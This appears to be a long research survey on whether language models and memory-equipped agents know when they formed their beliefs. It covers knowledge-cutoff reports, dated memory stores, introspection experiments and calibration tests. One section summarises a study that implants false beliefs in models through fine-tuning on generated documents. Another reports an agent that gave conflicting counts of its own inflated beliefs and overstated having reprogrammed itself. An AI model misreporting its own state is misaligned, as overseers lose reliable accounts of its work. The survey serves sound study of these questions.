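| Model | Model's report | Developer's date | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
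| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | Late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Three of the five models reported a cutoff well before the one their developer gave. The measured cutoffs are also imperfect, because a model may have learned to refuse questions about recent events even when it has some knowledge of them. Several models have no single cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 had less knowledge of events after February 2023 and almost none of events after December 2024, perhaps because different phases of training used different data.

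Even when a model reports its knowledge cutoff correctly, the report may not show self-knowledge. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the template that formats conversations for Llama models includes a line giving their cutoff as December 2023. A Llama model that gives this date may be copying it from its input.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what models know with what they claim to know, fact by fact, in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation rates and share prices. The models chose among several possible values and, in a separate question, said whether they knew the answer or were guessing. To measure knowledge, Qian and colleagues excluded numbers a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

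GPT-5 answered 76% of the remaining questions correctly, but said it knew only 38% of the facts in the full set. When it said it didn't know a fact, it still picked the right value 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for chance. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct value, $55.51. Some of these denials may be reasonable, because it is easier to recognize a number in a list than to recall it. Even so, "I don't know" is poor evidence that the model has no information.

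Other models erred in the opposite direction. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it claimed to know facts up to early 2023. Pęzik and colleagues found that the same model's knowledge of news lasted until 2023, so the date a model's knowledge ends depends on the subject. It also depends on the threshold. GPT-4o's claims extended one quarter past its knowledge under Qian and colleagues' main rule, but six quarters past it under a less strict one.

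Qian and colleagues also told the models to answer as they would have on a past date. GPT-5 then claimed prior knowledge of only 1% of the outcomes, down from 39%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Unlike rerunning the storeroom robot on its old inputs, an instruction can't recreate an earlier state of the model, because everything the model learned later is still in its weights.

A model can have two conflicting answers to what year it is. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the year directly and also inferred it from the verb tenses they predicted. They gave each model sentence openings such as "In 2019 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present- or future-tense verb. They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied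 current year. In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, this year was on average within about ten months of the cutoff.

The researchers then gave instructions stating a different year to a small OLMo 2 model that they had trained to use such statements. When they asked it directly for the year, the model gave the stated one in 94.6% of 351 cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the stated year in only 1.7%. For example, when told that it was 1988, the model wrote that the year was 1988 but kept using tenses that fitted 2022. Larger models also tended to keep their tenses despite such instructions, though less uniformly, and the most responsive one changed them correctly for 53% of the years. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence, the small model had no single belief about the current year.

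### Do implanted beliefs differ from older ones?

Researchers can also make a model acquire a belief at a known time and check whether it differs from the model's older beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) did this with false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Its most successful method was to fine-tune a model on 40,000 generated news articles, textbooks and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

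The resulting beliefs often behaved like genuine ones. A model that had learned the claim about cakes would use 450 °F when writing software for an oven. Most implanted beliefs also survived when the researchers told the model that its recent training had been false and to rely on common sense. When they only stated a claim in the model's instructions, the model used it in its work but often abandoned it when questioned.

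Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The model met something like the condition of use but not the condition of coherence, so whether it believed the law depends on which condition one considers more important.

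Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models, using probes trained to separate true from false statements about general knowledge. These probes classified most implanted claims as true. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into one model and trained probes to pick out the false ones, testing each probe on a fact it had not seen. These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events.

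Slocum and colleagues included the 20 true facts partly because of the work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. If every implanted fact had been false, a probe could have identified the false ones by how recently the model had learned them, without detecting anything about belief. Slocum and colleagues also ran the test without the true facts, so the probes could use recency. The probes then caught more of the claims about events before the cutoff, but still missed some of them and all of the claims about later events. Recency therefore doesn't seem to be enough for a probe to identify a plausible implanted belief.

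Even when a probe succeeds, the model may still believe the claim. The generated documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that their probe partly detected this difference in style. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask whether a model could use its own signal of training order to find recently implanted beliefs. They also ask whether developers could prevent this by making a new belief look old, but neither study tested either possibility.

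## Giving a language-model agent a dated store of beliefs

Since a network's weights don't show when it learned a fact, developers who want dates usually keep an agent's beliefs outside the network. The agent, a language model that can use tools and work over many sessions, writes statements to a database. Before the agent answers a question, a search program copies the relevant statements into the text the model reads. Each entry can have a source and dates, like an entry in the storeroom robot's memory. But a language model now has to turn people's words into statements and decide which ones conflict, and it can get both wrong.

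### From a message to a dated entry

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe one such store in *Zep*, a paper named after their company's memory service. The service represents people and things as points in a graph and facts as links between them. Each fact has a valid time and a transaction time, as in the database of taxi rules.

Suppose the manager now has an assistant that uses Zep, and writes to it on Monday 2 March: "Dana has kept the storeroom key since last Thursday." Zep processes the message in five steps:

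1. It saves the original message with the time the manager sent it.
2. A language model reads the message, along with the four before it, and extracts the fact that Dana keeps the key.
3. The model uses the sending time to turn "last Thursday" into 26 February. Zep also notes when it created the entry.
4. Zep looks for related facts. If the new fact repeats an old one, Zep treats it as a duplicate. If the two contradict each other and their periods overlap, Zep ends the old fact's validity on the day the new one begins.
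5. When someone asks a question, Zep searches by meaning, by exact words and by links in the graph, and passes the best matches to the model.

On Monday 16 March the manager writes, "Omar took over the key on Friday." The store should now contain:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana keeps the key | 26 February | 13 March | 2 March | 16 March |
| Omar keeps the key | 13 March | | 16 March | |

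Because Zep keeps the old entry, a program can use the table to find both who had the key on Saturday 14 March and who the assistant believed had it that day. Omar had the key, but the assistant still believed that Dana had it. To recover that belief, the program has to take the entries that existed on 14 March and ignore the end date that Zep added two days later. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a similar store designed to be queried for the state of its graph at a past moment.

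By default, the text Zep gives the model includes the period in which each fact was true, but not when Zep recorded or superseded it. The assistant could therefore say how long Omar has had the key, but not how long it has believed that he has it. A developer could fix this by adding those two dates to the text.

If a company loads old conversations into the store, even the recording date may not show when the agent learned each fact. A year of messages imported today would all get today's date, so their original sending times would be a better guide.

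Storing dates also doesn't guarantee that the search will use them. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories. It proposes arranging memories by when things happened, rather than when people talked about them, and searching the period that the question concerns. It reports gains of up to 12.2 percentage points over existing methods in the developers' tests.

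Stores also differ in what they do with an outdated entry. In Mem0, as *GASim* (2026) describes it, a language model chooses whether to add, update or delete an entry, while Mem0's graph version marks outdated relations as invalid instead of deleting them. *APEX-MEM* (2026) presents a store that only adds entries and resolves conflicts between them when someone asks a question.

How a store handles conflicting entries matters most when the model misjudges a conflict. For example, Dana and Omar might each have a key, but the model might decide that Omar's entry replaces Dana's. A store that deletes entries could then lose a true fact for good. Zep would wrongly mark Dana's entry as superseded, but someone could restore it. A store that only adds entries would keep both facts, but its model would have to judge the conflict again for every question.

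### Keeping opinions apart from facts

Zep doesn't record how strongly the agent believes a fact. Hindsight, a memory system that Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) present in *Hindsight is 20/20*, records this for some beliefs. It keeps separate collections for facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, neutral summaries of people and things, and the agent's opinions. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) notes that one can therefore look up what the agent knows about a subject separately from its opinions on that subject.

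Hindsight stores each opinion with a confidence between 0 and 1 and the time the agent formed it. It stores each fact with the period when it happened and the time someone mentioned it. The facts are beliefs too, since whoever supplied them may have been mistaken, but they have no confidence score, so an agent using Hindsight could say how sure it is that Python suits data science but not how sure it is that Alice works at Google.

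Hindsight usually forms an opinion while answering a question. The model retrieves relevant facts, writes its answer, and then extracts any opinions from that answer as first-person statements, each with a confidence score. The formation time is therefore often just when someone asked, as with the storeroom robot that drew its conclusion at time 85.

The opinion also depends on settings for how skeptical, literal and empathetic the agent should be. In one illustration, two agents have the same facts about remote work, but the trusting one favours it and the skeptical one thinks it harms performance. To explain such an opinion fully, an agent would have to cite its settings as well as its evidence.

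When a new fact arrives, a language model assesses how it affects each related opinion. A supporting fact raises confidence in that opinion by a fixed step, a weakening fact lowers it by one step, and a contradicting fact lowers it by two. In an example from Latimer and colleagues, an agent's confidence that Python is the best language for data science goes from 0.70 to 0.85 and then to 0.55, which fits a step of 0.15.

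This rule is much cruder than revision in NARS. With a step of 0.15, two supporting facts raise the confidence from 0.70 to its maximum of 1. A hundred more would not change it, and a single contradiction would still bring it back to 0.70. The confidence value is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence the agent has seen. Unlike NARS, which compares evidential bases, the published rule also doesn't check whether two supporting facts come from the same source.

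Each version of the Python opinion has a new timestamp, like a revised belief in NARS, so you can't tell from the latest version alone when the agent first formed a view. Hindsight's short description of the agent loses even more history. In one example, the description lists Colorado as the agent's birthplace, but after a user says it was Texas, the new version includes only Texas.

### Scores on time and updated knowledge

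Developers often test these stores on *LongMemEval* (2024), a benchmark of 500 questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant. Of the questions, 133 are about time and 78 are about information that changed. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) singles out these two types because answering them requires a system to tell an outdated value from its correction and work out when each was true. Thirty of the questions can't be answered from the conversations, and the system should say so.

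A language model grades the answers. It accepts a day count that is off by one, and an answer that mentions the old value as long as it also gives the new one. Each conversation history in the standard version is about 115,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

*MutMem* (2026) and *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) both test their developers' own systems. Yadav also tested a rival store, Letta, with the same model answering the questions.

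| Store and answering model | All questions | Time | Updates | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history, GPT-4o | 60.2% | 45.1% | 78.2% | Rasmussen and colleagues |
| Zep, GPT-4o | 71.2% | 62.4% | 83.3% | Rasmussen and colleagues |
| Hindsight, Gemini 3 Pro | 91.4% | 91.0% | 94.9% | Latimer and colleagues |
| MutMem | 91.8% | 96.1% | 93.1% | *MutMem* |
| Letta, Qwen 3.8 27B | 87.6% | 86.5% | 92.3% | Yadav |
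| MemStrata, Qwen 3.8 27B | 92.6% | 93.2% | 94.9% | Yadav |

In November 2026, the company supermemory (2026) reported 94.0% overall for its own product, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 answering. MemStrata reaches 95.0% if the grader checks each answer against the full conversation instead of only against a reference answer.

These figures can't be used to rank the stores, because the tests used different models and graders. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) warns that published LongMemEval scores generally come from vendors using their own methods. *Reglos* (2026), for example, reports 84.2% on time questions with Qwen3.8-27B answering. That is nine points below Yadav's figure, which came from a compressed version of the same model.

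Some published results have been misleading. According to *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026), a widely cited 96.6% score for a store called MemPalace measured how often its search found the right conversation, not how often a model answered correctly. *ZenBrain* (2026) reports that its lead over Mem0 disappeared once the developers fixed a bug that had stopped Mem0's memory from resetting between tasks.

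Even a fair test of this size gives little evidence of whether a dated store helps. The same model answered 464 questions correctly when Yadav gave it the whole history and 463 when it used MemStrata. The store used less than a quarter as much text, which reduced computing costs but didn't make the answers more accurate. Zep had raised GPT-4o's score by 11 points in early 2025, when models handled long texts less well.

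In this test, MemStrata also got 94.9% of the update questions right without marking anything as superseded. It gave the model dated passages from the conversation and let it find the latest value. Marking old values as superseded may still be useful in stores too large for this approach, but the benchmark doesn't show that it is.

Questions about longer histories are harder. When Yadav asked the same 500 questions about histories of roughly 1.5 million tokens, MemStrata's score fell to 85.4%, mostly because it did worse on questions about time and questions that combine several sessions. Hindsight's reported score on another benchmark, BEAM, with 10 million tokens, is 64.1%, compared with 40.6% for the next system. Researchers have also begun testing how well agents remember their own work. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) uses LongMemEval-V2, in which agents browse the web and the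 median record of a single task is over 100,000 tokens.

LongMemEval's time questions concern event time, meaning when things happened. A store could answer all of them correctly without recording when the agent came to believe anything. To test for belief times, a benchmark would need questions such as "On 14 March, who would you have said had the key?"

### Joining a language model to a symbolic reasoner

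In most of these stores, a language model does all the reasoning. A hybrid system uses a logic that tracks evidence explicitly for some of it. Such a system could use Isaev's version of NARS, which is written in MeTTa, the programming language of the AI research platform Hyperon. Isaev's program doesn't include a language model, and it limits its long-term memory to 10,000 concepts.

In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw, a hybrid agent in which a language model conducts the conversation and AtomSpace, Hyperon's database of symbolic statements, serves as memory. The agent revises its beliefs using NARS's logic. Goertzel finds that OmegaClaw agents have a more distinct character than ordinary chatbots, but this is a developer's impression, and he reports no benchmark score or comparison with the same language model without the symbolic memory.

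Goertzel's main example is an agent called Max Botnick, which had recorded seven beliefs about itself. According to Max, five of them were inflated, its own audit had missed this, and a colleague exposed the problem by questioning Max. Later in the same discussion, Max reported that the colleague had caught two of the seven. Goertzel doesn't explain the difference. Both counts came from the agent, so neither is a measurement. A record of each belief and the outcome of each challenge would have shown which count was correct.

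Max proposed scheduled audits to compare its beliefs across contexts, since it couldn't count on noticing the contradictions itself. Goertzel wrote in his subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself. But when he asked about this a few days later, Max replied that the audits it had built were not yet running in its main loop.

### When the store misstates what someone said

Zep's instructions for extracting dates can make the dates look more exact than they are. If a speaker gives only a year, the model records midnight on 1 January of that year. If a fact is in the present tense, the model treats it as true from the time of the message. Suppose the manager writes on 16 March that Omar works in the warehouse. Zep would date this from 16 March, even if Omar moved there from the shop in January. It would then use the same date to end the older fact, that Omar works in the shop, so both dates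 would be wrong.

Hindsight instructs the model to include the day of the week with every date. The example in the instructions is "Saturday, June 9, 2024", but that date was a Sunday.

Yadav found signs of this problem in answers a model wrote from Zep's entries. He reviewed 30 answers that an ordinary grader had accepted but a stricter grader, which could see the conversation, had rejected. The main point was right in 27, but 25 added a detail the conversation didn't support, most often an exact date where the speaker had said only "last week" or "last year". Because the sample contained only rejected answers, it doesn't show how common such errors are. The answering model may have added some of the dates itself.

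A developer can check for this by linking each entry to the original message, as Zep does, and having a second model or a person compare the two. When a speaker gives a vague date, the store should record a range, so that "in 2022" becomes 1 January to 31 December 2022. MemStrata stores exact passages instead of paraphrases and verifies that they match the original, though a model can still misunderstand an accurate quotation.

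### When a copy gets a new date

Agents often summarize what they have retrieved and save the summaries as new entries. Suppose that on 20 March the assistant retrieves the old entry about Dana and saves a note that "Dana keeps the storeroom key". The note is now the newest entry about the key, though its information is old, like the calendar entry that Alice's new phone stamped with Friday's date. Since Zep gives priority to newer information, it might even mark the correct entry about Omar as superseded.

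Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such copies in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*. For each of 190 questions, they stored an outdated answer in four memory systems and later added a verified correction. The model's final answers were 98% accurate when the systems had only stored the outdated answer, or had also retrieved it six times without saving new copies. Accuracy fell to 64–68% when the systems had saved a new copy after each retrieval. The copies remained almost as prominent after 30 further searches, although the systems had stopped writing new ones.

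Their remedy resembles NARS's evidential base. Every copy keeps the label of its original source, and the model is given at most one entry from each source. After a verified correction, the outdated entries stay in the store but are no longer shown to the model. With a further step that directs the model to the correction, average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% across the histories with copies and those with retrieval alone.

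Without that last step, the model had lost the old answer but often didn't find the new one, and accuracy was only 63.7%. In a separate test with missing or unreliable corrections, the full method reduced accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. An agent should therefore keep using an old entry until it has a trustworthy replacement. The benchmark supplied the source labels, which a working agent would have to maintain itself.

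To keep the dates right, a copy needs both its own record time and the formation time of the belief it repeats. The assistant's note would then have a record time of 20 March and a formation time of 2 March, so a program that compared formation times would still choose the entry about Omar. The developer can test this by having the agent copy an old entry after a correction and checking that the agent's answer and the date it states stay the same.

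### When the store and the weights disagree

Writing an entry to a store doesn't change the network's weights, so an agent may report a belief that it doesn't act on. Suppose a sales tax rose from 20% to 21% after the model was trained, and the store contains the new rate. When someone asks for the rate, the agent finds the entry and says 21%, but it may still use 20% in a formula when asked for an invoice spreadsheet.

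The small OLMo model failed in much the same way. It named whatever year it was told but kept using verb tenses that fitted another year. The evidence from memory stores is less direct. *MutMem*'s search found the relevant evidence for every LongMemEval question, yet 41 of the 500 answers were wrong. In many of these cases the model may simply have misread the evidence, since its weights contain little about a user's private life that could conflict with the store.

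The agent may also have used 20% because its search never retrieved the new rate, for example because the request for a spreadsheet didn't mention tax. Li and colleagues separate three things that developers can check in turn: whether the store contains a claim, whether the search retrieves it, and whether the model uses it in its answer. The weights are the likely cause only if the new rate was in the model's context and the model still used the old one.

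To test for a conflict, the developer can ask the agent for the tax rate and give it a task that depends on the rate, such as the invoice. The developer runs both with the stored rate set to 21%, then to 25%, and then with no entry. If the agent's stated rate changes with the store but its invoices always use 20%, it is reporting the rate from the store while acting on the one in its weights.

Running the agent without an entry is also useful when the store and the weights agree. If a user tells the agent on 2 March that Paris is the capital of France, the store will date that belief to 2 March, although the model would have given the same answer the day before. If the agent still answers "Paris" with the entry removed, it shouldn't claim to have believed this only since 2 March.

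## Testing whether a system's reports about its beliefs are true

An agent that says "I have believed this since 2 March" may have read the date from a record, worked it out from the conversation or made it up. Even an invented date can be right, so a good test has to check both whether the report is true and whether it depends on the state it describes.

Reports about sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words, show why both checks matter. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But anyone who reads a wild sentence can guess that the temperature was high. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models judged their own text no better than another model judged the same text.

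*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets stricter conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written and can reread. The model must also register the state before putting it into words. A model may fail this last condition if researchers stimulate it so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" without having recognized anything about itself beforehand.

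### Comparing reports with a known record

Engineers can test a symbolic system most directly, because they can log everything it does. For the storeroom robot, they would record each conclusion and the clock time when the robot reached it, ask the robot when it formed each belief, and count the right, wrong and missing answers. The OpenNARS runs about cats and wolves did not include this count.

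The engineers need to keep this log outside the robot. If they compare the robot's answers only with its own trace, they learn whether it reads the trace correctly, but not whether the trace is correct or complete.

The engineers also need cases in which a sensible guess would be wrong. If a robot always drew its conclusion as soon as it had enough evidence, it could give the right date every time by recalculating it from its findings. The engineers should therefore delay some conclusions by random amounts. If the robot had enough evidence at time 50 but drew the conclusion at time 85, an answer of 50 would show that it was reconstructing its history.

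Researchers can't log a neural network's beliefs in this way, but they can train it to have known preferences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. For example, a model choosing between flats might have to give quiet twice as much weight as size. The models then reported these weights accurately. Knowing what people usually want in a flat wouldn't have helped, because the weights were random.

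Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored facts about their own preferences during training and recited them later, without observing their choices as they made them. This would be a serious objection to treating the results as evidence that a model can observe its own thinking. It matters less for dates, because the storeroom's manager wants a correct date, even if the model is reciting a stored one.

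### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A system's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 80% of the statements it gives a probability of 80% should be true. Researchers can check calibration without access to the system's internals, which makes it the easiest test to run on commercial models.

Much of the work on language models goes back to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who studied models of roughly GPT-3's ability. They measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, and P(IK), the probability it assigns, before answering, to knowing the answer. They found that models could judge their own knowledge fairly well, but later studies were less encouraging. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) summarizes broad evaluations that found systematic overconfidence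 and large effects from the wording of the question. Training may be part of the cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models gave an answer and a probability p that it was correct. The researchers scored each answer by

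(p − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of these values is the Brier score, and lower is better. A model that says 90% adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% gets an average of 0.1875.

| | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 |
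| Guessing, with 25% confidence | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Not compared here | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, so a user would have been better off ignoring their stated confidence.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as self-knowledge, which makes the top two rows look more alike than they are. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had given 82.7% confidence for every question, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was about 28% lower because its confidence was higher on the questions it got right. A constant 70.5% would have given the volunteer 0.208, and the volunteer's actual score was about half that. By this measure, the volunteer was better than Gemini at telling right answers from wrong ones. But there was only one volunteer, who could search the internet for a minute per question.

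A model could also do well on such a varied test just by recognizing which types of question are hard. It could tell, without assessing its own knowledge, that few people could name the fifth word of a chapter. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) used a narrower task and found that, for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a confidence score mostly reflected which model had answered.

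Calibration is still worth testing, because a reliable probability helps users decide how far to trust an answer, regardless of where the probability came from. But a well-calibrated "80% sure" isn't evidence that the model inspected a belief. Testing for that requires checking whether an outsider could have given the same figure.

### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

People can feel their own hunger, but others have to infer it from signs such as a facial expression or a rumbling stomach. Philosophers call this way of knowing one's own mental states privileged access. A language model would have privileged access if it could use information about its own internal state that an outside observer lacks.

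Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models about their own hypothetical behaviour. A typical question gave the model an unfinished sentence and asked for the second character of the text it would write next. The researchers then ran the model on the sentence to get the true answer. The test had three steps:

1. They trained a first model on many such questions about itself.
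2. They trained a second model on the same questions and answers about the first model.
3. They asked both to predict the first model's behaviour on new kinds of task.

If the training examples were the only source of information, the first model should have had no advantage. In fact each model predicted itself best:

| Model whose behaviour was the target | Predicting itself | Prediction by the other model |
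|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being generally more capable. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, so the gap didn't close.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

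The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name they would give a story's main character. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change an answer after a user questioned it, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama.

Binder and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both the successes and the failures. The model may work out internally how its answer would begin, then report the property it was asked about. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and report its second letter, "u". It can't do this for a whole film review. Like Evans's transparency method, this shows what the model would say now but not when it formed that belief.

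Another possible explanation is that the two models differ. A model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, so its answers may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which were nearly identical. For example, two might differ only in the random numbers that started their training.

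Song and colleagues measured each model's preference between two sentences by comparing the probabilities it assigned to them and by asking it which was better English. If a model could introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, but they didn't. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25 in this experiment, even when both came from the same model, and similarity between models accounted for any apparent advantage. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result.

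These findings don't directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before training (GPT-4o started at 32.6%). Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves. Together, the studies suggest that models don't have privileged access by default on these tasks, though training may produce it for short answers.

Even with training, models don't always gain privileged access to their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour. Both improved a great deal, but each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal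 nor reliable.

### Changing the state and checking the report

Researchers can test more directly whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state without changing the text. Lindsey did this with a method called concept injection. To get a pattern for "bread", for example, researchers record a model's activations when it is asked about bread and subtract its average activations for other words. They then add this pattern to the model's activations while it answers a different question.

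Lindsey told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before using the word for it, and then identified it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% rate is for the layer and injection strength that worked best, so it is close to the model's maximum in this setting.

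In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had affected the model's words but not its report about itself. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection.

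One worry is that injections simply make models say "yes" more often. Lindsey found no such increase on unrelated questions to which the right answer was "no". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts and stricter controls. These are the highest rates they found at any layer, leaving out incoherent responses:

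| Model | Noticed an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

With only 30 trials, Qwen's actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. Injections also made Qwen answer "yes" to some absurd questions. At one setting, it answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" to the real question more often, so a bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect, at least at the layers that Lederman and Mahowald consider most reliable.

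The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the correct concept, and 74.8% of Qwen's were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Such a model might detect that someone had tampered with one of its beliefs, yet be unable to identify which one.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect a change to their internal state. In the original experiment, every injected trial was also an unusual trial, so a model could have passed by sensing only that something was odd. They therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both passed the original test, but they often labelled these trials as injections too. When the researchers let them choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated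 "thought" and neither, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither".

Results also vary considerably with the instructions. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when researchers gave it a document about introspection before the test, but such information helped Qwen-32B.

A high score may also mean only that the task was easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple probe on the activations reached 99.1%, and even on an untrained network it reached 37.2%. The alteration was four times the size of a typical activation and left an easily read trace. When the researchers made an equally strong change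 at a later layer, the model's accuracy dropped to 37.7%.

Rubin and colleagues don't think this rules out introspection. They argue that being able to find an altered sentence is little evidence of being able to do harder tasks, such as explaining a chain of reasoning. The date when a system learned something also leaves a much fainter trace than a large artificial change does, as the probes for training order showed.

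A better test would look at how the model produces its report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's decision and its report about that decision share part of their computation. Training may also help. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models on altered activations so that their reports follow the internal signal they are meant to describe, instead of something that usually accompanies it.

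### Measuring a belief while the model answers

Injecting "bread" doesn't change anything the model believes. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) worked with something closer to beliefs. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions that came with a false claim. A prompt might cite the BBC as saying that France's capital is New York, and then ask what the capital is. The model has two candidate answers, one from its training and one from the prompt, and it reasons in writing before it commits to one.

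To measure how strongly each candidate is present, the researchers take the activations at one point in this reasoning and insert them into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, that point counts towards Paris. They repeat this at many points in the text and many layers of the network, and call the share of points that count towards an answer its "belief dominance". Subtracting New York's share from Paris's gives a number between −1 and 1, which is positive when Paris has the larger share.

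The measure changed as expected with the prompts. For plain factual questions, Gemma's median difference was 0.45 in favour of the answer it had learned. When the prompt asserted a false answer, the difference fell to −0.35. Llama's median fell less, from 0.61 to 0.21, and still favoured the learned answer. Attributing the false claim to an encyclopedia moved both models further than attributing it to an anonymous Reddit post.

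The researchers then strengthened the candidate that the model had not chosen. Depending on the model and task, this moved the model's preference in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A small shift counted as a success even if the final answer stayed the same. Still, the result is good evidence that the patterns influence what the model does, as Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires.

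The evidence that models can monitor these beliefs is much weaker. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the dominance scores into low, medium and high. They showed each model 30 questions with the correct labels, without explaining what the labels meant, and asked it to label new questions. On factual questions, the models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second task, which involved working out what a pronoun referred to, Llama did hardly better than chance.

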